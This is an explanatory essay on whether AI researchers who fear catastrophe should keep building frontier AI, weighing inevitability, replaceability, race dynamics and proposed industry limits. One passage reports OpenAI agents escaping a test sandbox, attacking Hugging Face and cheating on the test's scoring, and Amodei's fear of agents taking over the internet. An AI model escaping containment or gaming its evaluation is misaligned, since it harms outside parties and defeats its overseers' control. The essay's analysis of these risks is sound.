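# Should researchers who think advanced AI could be catastrophic keep building it?

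## The choice and the argument for staying

Many of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems believe that such systems could one day kill humanity or permanently take control from it, but they keep building them. A few have resigned over this, including Jacob Coxon, who left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. Those who stay often argue that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among those building it. Whether they are right is a question in applied ethics, but much of the answer depends on facts about companies, careers and governments.

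A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Capabilities research* is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. It includes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Coxon worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Capabilities research also includes developing better algorithms, which can make a model more capable without more computing power, as the Center for AI Safety explains in *AISN #85*. *Safety research* is work whose main aim is to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect and contain them when they do not. Its best-known branch is alignment research, the study of how to keep AI systems acting as humans intend as their abilities grow. *Catastrophe* means an outcome in which AI kills a large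 part of humanity or permanently takes control from it.

### Estimates of the risk

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent. A syndicated commentary that NDTV carried in the same week of September 2026 gives the same range for things going "really, really badly". Neither article dates the estimate, and both phrases could cover outcomes short of extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a set probability of disaster, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do.

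Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was more specific. On 8 September 2026, hours after Coxon announced his resignation, Hubinger wrote on the social network X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put his own estimate at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than the most capable humans. Hubinger did not resign. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that Anthropic has not adopted his figure as its own. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quotes a follow-up in which he called the risk from present models low. He is worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement,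 in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same.

Other insiders' estimates of the risk vary widely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 per cent, a figure he finds absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Both spoke in video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which the Czech site SMARTmania describes in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade concedes that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave 10 to 20 per cent in August 2026 but said in the same interview that anyone who offers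 such a number is making a wild guess.

Surveys also include researchers who have not chosen to speak up. The latest large one is the fourth in a series that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power, the mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median 10 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave them at least 25 per cent.

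The 2023 round had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the question's wording, which covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent who answered 10 per cent may have thought extinction itself much less likely. The doubling of the median looks more dramatic than the two-point rise in the mean because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a fairly modest share of them change their minds.

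Only a tenth of those invited replied. AI Impacts also thinks its sample under-represents staff of frontier developers, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it drew names from. The survey therefore gives a rough picture of opinion in the wider field and a poorer one of opinion among the people who face the choice directly. A newer poll by the outlet Cybernews, which Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports, surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or higher. The poll is too small to establish a trend, but its results don't suggest that the worry has faded.

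Worry about the risk has not led researchers to agree on how fast AI should be developed. In the 2024 answers, 34 per cent were most optimistic about a faster pace, 34 per cent about a slower one, and 29 per cent about the current pace.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to cheat on it. The incident made the question of whether to keep building AI more pressing because a loss of control was no longer only a forecast. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss it, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too fast, according to a New York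 Times report reprinted in The Irish Times.

### Three defences of carrying on

Some builders think the benefits justify the risk. Amodei trained as a biologist and came to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up the search for treatments. He expects it to advance medicine and science and to reduce poverty. On this view, humanity is like a gravely ill patient considering a dangerous operation. An obvious objection is that the patient consents to the operation, while most people have not consented to the risks of AI. The commentary in NDTV makes a version of this objection when it calls for a more democratic decision. The argument from benefits would apply even to a company with no competitors, but it weakens as the estimated risk rises or if a slower route would keep most of the benefits.

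Others say that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, much as engineers can plan a spacecraft's safety on the ground but cannot fully test it there. OpenAI's practice of "iterative deployment" follows this reasoning. The company releases a model, studies what goes wrong and corrects it in the next. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'* reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, describes a similar tentative plan across the industry, in which developers hope to build AI that can align its successors better than humans can align present systems. This argument is a good reason to study the strongest existing models, but a weaker reason to make the next one stronger as quickly as possible. It also assumes that the mistakes will be small enough to survive and repair.

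The remaining defence is that if one developer slows down, another will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better for the responsible one to do it first. Anthropic made this case in June 2026. It granted that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but warned that everyone could end up less safe if the slowdown "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" (quoted in Olson, *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*).

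In practice people combine these defences. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe construction was not possible. Only the reason about authoritarian states depends on what others would do. Refuting it would not answer the argument from benefits, and that argument gives no reason to believe that the race is unavoidable.

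Marks lists commercial incentives and competition from less safety-conscious developers as the forces that keep companies in the race, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public when Coxon left. A self-interested person can still give a sound argument, but the incentive is a reason to check the premises closely. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

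### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the defence that rests on what others will do runs as follows.

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever I do.
2. My taking part makes the outcome better, or at least no worse.
3. What matters morally is the difference I make.

Therefore I may take part, or even should.

Premise 1 is the *inevitability argument*. Premise 2 has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version, the *shaping argument*, is that the presence of careful people makes the outcome safer. The weaker version is that taking part does no harm, which usually depends on *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. Premise 3, the only purely moral one, is that people should judge an act by its *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened otherwise.

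Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a certain researcher stays out of the field and 19.99 per cent if she joins a frontier developer. Premise 3 says to compare those two figures, so by that measure she lowers the risk by joining, even though she helps to build something with a one-in-five chance of disaster. But if nobody would build the technology without her, the risk without her is zero, and joining adds almost 20 percentage points. Premise 1 determines which baseline applies. If it is true, the danger exists even if she stays out, and she is not responsible for it.

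A person can think the risk of catastrophe is high and still use this argument, because it depends only on the difference between the risk if they join and the risk if they don't. That difference may favour joining as easily when the risk is 50 per cent as when it is 1 per cent. The appeal to AI's benefits, by contrast, gets harder to sustain as the risk rises.

The weaker and stronger versions of premise 2 support different conclusions. If someone equally able and careful would have taken the job, the researcher does neither harm nor good by taking it, so the most she can conclude is that she *may*. To conclude that she *should*, she has to be better than her replacement in a way that affects the outcome, and the job has to be better than her other options, such as safety research outside the companies. Two reasons people often give together, "they would only hire someone else" and "they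 need people like me", are therefore in tension. Both can be partly true, since even a very small difference between her and her replacement can matter when the stakes are this high. Reducing the risk of an event that would kill all of roughly eight billion people by a hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If she is wrong about the direction of her effect and raises the risk by that amount, she causes 800,000 deaths in expectation.

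There are also objections to each premise. Premise 1 leaves open when the technology arrives and who builds it, and people who cannot prevent it may still speed it up. Olson challenges premise 2 by asking why a leap in AI capability should make everyone safer merely because it happens first at Anthropic. The objection to premise 3 is based on *complicity*, which is moral responsibility for a wrong that a person contributes to but does not commit alone. A person may be complicit even if their contribution changes nothing.

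### Person, company, country

The "I" in these premises can stand for a researcher, a company or a country, and a premise that is true for one can be false for another.

For a single researcher, premise 1 is about as safe as a claim about the future can be. The NDTV commentary assumes that companies will replace staff who quit. Premise 2 is harder to defend, and the case for it has to be made separately for each job. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a similar choice. After years of investigating the dangers of AI for a grantmaker, he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Neither man's reasoning would apply unchanged to an engineer whose job is to make the next model more capable.

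Both premises are larger claims when applied to a company. Amodei applies premise 2 to Anthropic when he says it set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Premise 1 becomes the claim that competitors would fill the gap if a company withdrew, and Chinese start-ups' competitive models give this some support. Yet a frontier developer is far harder to replace than an engineer, and its withdrawal might at least slow the field. Irving thinks the companies overstate how far they are trapped in a coordination problem, in which each would stop only if the others did. He thinks they could stop unilaterally.

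Most of the leading research takes place in the United States, so premise 1 is weakest when "I" is the American government. That government could halt several frontier developers at once. It could not determine on its own whether China would carry on, but China's decision may depend on what the United States does. Amodei's programme includes coordination with China on safety, which would be pointless if nothing could influence the pace abroad. Displacement is easier to predict below the national level. The Center for AI Safety expects that when some American states block data centres, the companies will build them in other states, and that under a nationwide ban they would build abroad.

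A premise that holds at one level may fail at another. Each of a thousand engineers can truthfully say that her colleagues would finish the model without her, but it does not follow that anyone would finish it if all thousand stopped. Employees can also act together, as when more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to pace frontier development. Premise 2 has the same problem. A company might lower the total risk while one of its capabilities researchers raises it, and a safety researcher might do good inside a company that the world would be safer without.

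## Would advanced AI be built anyway?

People who say that advanced AI is inevitable may mean that somebody will build it eventually, so long as civilisation keeps doing science. They may instead mean that somebody will build it by about a certain date, such as 2030. Or they may mean that a few competing private companies will build it, using today's training methods and deciding for themselves, as they do now, which safeguards are enough.

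The claim that somebody will eventually build advanced AI does not establish when or how they will build it. It could arrive in 2030 or 2130, and it could be built by a company in a hurry or by an international laboratory under inspection. The date matters because safety research takes time. If researchers need ten more years to find a reliable way of aligning superintelligence, a world that builds it in five years is in much greater danger than one that builds it in fifteen. Even two programmes that finish in the same year could have very different safeguards. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* relies on the distinction between whether AI is built and how. It grants that the world may have lost the power to stop AI's advance but holds that governments can still write the rules for it.

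Even if advanced AI would eventually be built anyway, a researcher's work may still affect when it is built or what safeguards it has. She therefore needs a further argument to show that staying out would prevent nothing.

### The case for inevitability

The best-known version of the claim that possible technologies will eventually be built is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*, set out in *Superintelligence* (2014). The conjecture is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. It appeals partly because small yearly chances accumulate over time. If a technology has a 2 per cent chance of being completed in any given year, it has an 87 per cent chance of existing within a century, but only an 18 per cent chance within a decade. The conjecture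 would be false if a worldwide ban on a single technology lasted for ever.

Bostrom still sees a role for policy. In the same book he points out that it also matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones.

The history of science offers another kind of evidence. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He thought independent discovery by several people was the normal case, and that many discoveries credited to one person had other discoverers who gave up when they saw the result in print.

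Such lists are good evidence that a particular inventor is seldom essential, but poor evidence about when a discovery could have been made. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, but almost nobody noticed, and three botanists arrived at them separately in 1900. The lists also leave out inventions that nobody made. And most of the people on them were free to pursue their ideas, so the lists are weak evidence of what happens when governments or colleagues ask scientists to stop.

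In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computation, and that somebody was probably bound to find it once humanity invented the transistor. If one company doesn't build it, he argued, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian states would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them not to, because the economic and military value is so high and nobody can enforce a ban.

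The remark about the simple formula is better support for the claim that powerful AI will eventually arrive than for any particular date. Computation on the necessary scale is scarce and expensive, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Amodei relies on this scarcity in the same essay when he recommends denying chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies. He expects this to hold them back by a few years, giving democracies time to build more carefully. If that would work, policy can change both when one country gets powerful AI and how carefully another builds it.

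By a rough calculation, if a treaty froze computing power at today's level and algorithms kept improving at the old rate, a capability that had been five years away would be about twelve years away. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has estimated that the computing power behind frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Taking 4.5 for the first figure, the two trends together multiply effective computing power by about 13.5 a year. With only algorithms improving, progress would run at ln 3 / ln 13.5, or about 42 per cent, of its former speed. AI's growing help with algorithm research would shorten the delay, while researchers' need for computing power to test new algorithms would lengthen it.

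The gaps between competitors give some support to Amodei's claim that others would build AI nearly as fast. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. These include both American and Chinese models. Both estimates predate the acceleration that developers reported in the middle of 2026, so the gaps may have changed.

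Lags this short suggest that one company's withdrawal would not delay a given capability for long. But they show how fast followers move when someone is ahead of them. Followers can read the leader's papers, train on its models' outputs and raise money from investors who have already seen that the method works. If the leaders all stopped, a rival seven months behind might need much longer than seven months to reach the next level, because it would have to work out the methods itself.

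The prediction about authoritarian states is mostly about China. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the fear behind it, arguing that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not show that the country threatens anyone else. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats repression at home as proof of aggression abroad, but Amodei also worries about what any state could do to others if it alone had powerful AI. Neither position settles whether China's government would continue if the United States offered to stop. The two governments have got as far as a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but not a mutual limit on AI development.

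### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that advanced AI is not inevitable. She rejects the assumption that people always build whatever would be useful, and lists technologies that societies have slowed or largely left alone, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and many lines of medical research. One example is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Regulators, funders and public distaste achieved much of this restraint without a world government. Grace also doubts that self-interest compels anyone to race to build a technology that would kill the winner.

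Her list mixes strong examples with weak ones. Some of the technologies may not have been profitable, and holding back a vaccine can lead to many deaths. None of the examples refutes Bostrom's conjecture, since a technology delayed by fifty years can still arrive. But they are evidence against the idea that a technology's usefulness determines when it gets built. Their relevance to AI depends on how closely they resemble it, and three cases from biology are worth examining in detail.

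In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded rules, which required stricter containment for riskier experiments and kept a few of the most dangerous off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on this model in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 human insulin from modified bacteria was on sale. The moratorium delayed some work by months and changed the conditions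 it was done under, but it didn't stop the technology, and Berg's group had not meant it to.

The Soviet Union meanwhile ran a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention it had signed in 1972. Voluntary restraint among scientists who published their work did not stop this military programme from coming to use genetic engineering.

Heritable human genome editing means altering an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced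 him to three years in prison. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. By the end of 2025 nobody had credibly reported any such births beyond the three children from He's experiment, although an American company, Preventive, had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. China punished a scientist who had given it a lead, though no treaty required it to, which counts against the assumption that authoritarian states always keep developing a technology when others hold back.

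In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet build. The molecules of living organisms have a particular handedness, and those of a mirror organism would have the opposite one. Amodei explains that existing enzymes might be unable to break such organisms down, so they could spread without control and in the worst case destroy all life on earth. According to the report that accompanied the warning, someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. They gave up little compared with what AI companies would forgo, and holding back will be harder when the work gets easier.

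| Technology | Profit in prospect | Military value | Ease of detecting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Uncertain at the time, very large later | Considerable | Low, since ordinary laboratories could do the work |
| Heritable genome editing | Modest | Little in the near term | Low during the work, higher after a birth |
| Mirror bacteria | Small, since mirror-image drugs do not require whole organisms | Doubtful, since a weapon would also threaten its user | Moderate while few laboratories have the skills |
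| Frontier AI | Trillions of dollars a year, by Amodei's estimate | Very high | High for the largest training runs, low for research on algorithms |

Profit and military value make AI harder to restrain than any of the three. The biologists of 1974 had no large industry behind them. But AI development is easier to detect. The largest training runs require huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city, which is difficult to hide from satellites or from the chips' makers, whereas He Jiankui needed only a laboratory and a fertility clinic. This advantage may not last if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on much less hardware.

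Whether advanced AI would be built anyway also depends a good deal on what governments think it is. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except on biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that nobody could control. Governments have a selfish reason to accept limits on superintelligence if they believe it would be deadly to its owner, like a mirror bacterium, and to refuse them if they believe they could control it as a weapon.

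### How belief in a race can produce one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warned that talk of a race is dangerous even when no race is under way. It makes rivals less willing to cooperate and makes caution seem like a luxury. It can also start a race. One country hears that another is rushing to dominate AI and increases its own effort, and the other country sees that as confirmation of its fears.

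Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but the United States went on to build more than a thousand.

Two developers who would both prefer mutual restraint may still race if neither is confident enough that the other will hold back. In an example with invented units, each developer values both holding back at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Each therefore does best by doing whatever the other does. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds, so if each puts the other's chance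 of holding back at 60 per cent, both will race.

In this example, if developers widely believe that nobody can slow AI down, *p* falls, which helps to make the belief true. Reliable inspection raises *p*, because each side can see what the other is doing. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each developer would do better by racing whatever it believed about its rival. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would not be enough to escape it. Somebody would have to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising whoever broke the agreement.

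AI developers may be in either position. A company that expects the leader to win an enormous market has a reason to defect even from an agreement it likes, but that reason is much weaker for a company that expects uncontrolled AI to ruin everyone, including itself. Several leaders now say that they would slow down if others did. If they mean it, their payoffs are close to the first set, and the obstacle is that they don't trust each other to slow down.

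### From "untenable" to necessary

In January 2026 Amodei saw room for only a slight slowdown in AI development, which chip controls on autocracies would make possible. In June he wrote in a policy essay that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable within a few months, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said the same month that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes and criticises that statement. The project doubts the danger itself, since its own research challenges the claim that recursive self-improvement in software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI.

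In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. He said AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically accelerated progress since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as the attackers but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

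He does not think he was wrong to reject a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so extra time would have taught researchers little. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan calls for outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

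This explains why Amodei came to value time more highly, but not why slowing down had become more feasible. The formula for AI was as simple in September as in January, the profits were no smaller, and no international body had gained the power to enforce a limit. Either the January essay overstated the obstacles or the September plan may fail because of them. Amodei acknowledges that the plan may fail, noting that some steps may be much harder than others and that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

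The change is partly one of degree. In January he rejected "substantially" slowing AI progress, and in September he promised that progress would still seem fast. But he now accepts that companies and governments could delay critical levels of capability by a year or two, and that the delay would matter. So he no longer argues that the date is inevitable, at least within that range, and his whole programme depends on the form of AI still being undecided.

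In November he still called stopping or pausing infeasible, while proposing laws that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. But enforcing a two-year slowdown would require ways to measure progress, inspect data centres and punish cheating, and enforcing a longer halt would require much the same. A longer halt would be harder because it would cost more and tempt more countries to cheat, but it differs from the slowdown he supports in degree, not in kind. Much of his case against stopping therefore has to rest on his other reasons, that AI's benefits are great and that careful companies can build it safely.

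Competition still limits what a company does alone. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using new models to help build their successors. But Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days.

The companies' own choices also partly determine how fast AI advances. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, Kahn (2026) reports that METR estimated AI research and development at Anthropic was progressing twice as fast by October, probably because the company was using AI to automate it. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from a 30 per cent speed-up to a tripling. Even a 30 per cent speed-up would be hard to reconcile with the idea that advanced AI has a fixed date of arrival.

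### Can competitors agree on a limit?

Outside researchers had suggested ways for developers to stop together before the companies suggested any. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. The other participating developers would learn of the failure and pause too, and all would resume only once adequate safeguards were in place. The scheme depends on the tests catching dangerous capabilities and on rivals believing one another's results.

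On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), offered the industry a different basis for agreement. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or code it has not seen. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower values are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69.

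Pachocki published previously undisclosed OpenAI scores. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks that "as soon as 2027" AI-driven research could produce a flood of pretraining advances, faster than safety work could match.

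He therefore proposed limits on perplexity and other measurements that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One sufficient milestone, for example, would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once developers had met the milestone for the first limit, they could move on to the next. He wanted to pace development in these stages, and he accepted from the outset that advanced AI would eventually arrive.

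A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on computing power, because the cap would gradually become less effective as algorithms improved, while the perplexity limit would apply however a developer had made its model stronger. Developers can also track perplexity while a model is still training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that they often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it.

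The measure also has serious gaps, several of which Pachocki lists himself (reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*). Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's own graph, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit on perplexity alone, set just below GPT-4's score, would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Any workable agreement would also have to include the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions but has not specified.

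The proposal also tests whether competitors can agree. OpenAI gave up something to make it, since the published scores show rivals where it stands, and this gives others more reason to believe the company than a statement of good intentions would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the plan, and Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would publish their scores too. thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to do so, adding that Anthropic prefers to judge models by tests of their capabilities but has not named a concrete alternative. PYMNTS reports doubts among Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score does not prove accuracy, and from Microsoft's AI chief, who says different companies' scores cannot be compared directly.

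The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign, in Pachocki's post or in the first press report on it, that any other developer had agreed to his proposed limits. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the plan does not settle who would verify compliance. Government might enforce limits, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes a likely clash between President Trump, who opposes broad restrictions, and a newly elected Democratic Congress. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date for one, so even OpenAI has not yet committed to stopping at any particular score.

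## How much difference one researcher makes

Competitors have not yet agreed on a limit, so for now a researcher who wants AI to advance more slowly can do little except withhold her own work. Premise 1 is close to certain for any one researcher: somebody will build advanced AI without her, though perhaps later. Her departure might make no difference, either because somebody else takes over her work or because the loss of one person among thousands is too small to matter.

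### Who fills the vacancy

Suppose an engineer leaves a team that makes training runs more efficient. Her company might hire a replacement, share out her tasks among her colleagues, or drop one of the team's projects. If it hires, it takes the next-best candidate, and according to the EA Forum, her replaceability depends on how that person compares with her. If the newcomer takes six months to become 95 per cent as productive as she was, the company loses some work in those months and 5 per cent of her output afterwards.

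The newcomer also leaves a job behind. If he comes from a rival frontier developer, the rival now has a vacancy to fill. If he comes from a bank, AI has gained a worker. If he comes from a safety organisation, capabilities research makes up its loss, but safety research loses a worker. The chain ends when somebody enters from outside the field or an employer leaves a post empty. The effect on the pace of AI depends on how far the total labour in capabilities research has fallen by then. It also depends on where the engineer herself goes. When Coxon moved from one frontier developer to another, from which he later resigned, the field did not lose a worker.

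Economists study such effects through elasticities, as the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts notes. The elasticity of labour supply is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do a job rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the number of people employers want to hire falls. When one person withdraws, labour becomes slightly scarcer and pay rises slightly, which attracts some new workers and discourages some hiring. In a simple competitive market, the lasting loss for each person who withdraws is

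demand elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

With a supply elasticity of 1.4 and a demand elasticity of 0.6, for example, the field loses 0.3 of a worker when one researcher leaves. If employers will pay any wage to keep headcount fixed, demand elasticity is zero and they replace her completely. If nobody else can acquire her skills, supply elasticity is zero and the field loses one full worker. Training a researcher takes years, so the loss should be larger over one year than over ten.

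The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours did much to popularise the idea. One of its early examples was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Somebody else would probably have taken her job and saved many of the same patients, so her counterfactual effect is smaller than 100 lives. William MacAskill, a co-founder, used similar reasoning in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) to defend well-paid but morally controversial careers for people who give away much of their pay. If somebody else would otherwise take the job and keep the money, refusing it would lose the donations without preventing the harm.

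The organisation soon grew more cautious. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd, its other co-founder, still thought the argument was good but doubted that it told people much about real career choices. When somebody turns down a skilled job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and leaves the post empty. Surgery fits the replaceability argument unusually well because many more people want to train as surgeons than hospitals can take. 80,000 Hours lists "ignoring direct harm" among the misuses of the argument and gives the example of a person considering a job that some people think is harmful, such as certain work in finance. A capabilities researcher who sets aside the danger of her work because a colleague would otherwise do it is reasoning in the same way.

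### "Someone else might"

In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) asks when researchers should hold back work that others could easily misuse, such as software for faking videos. He rejects the reply that someone else will do it anyway, partly because nobody is certain to make any particular advance. Others, he writes, "might do it with a certain likelihood". If that likelihood is 90 per cent, refusing has a 10 per cent chance of preventing the work, which may matter a great deal if the work is very harmful.

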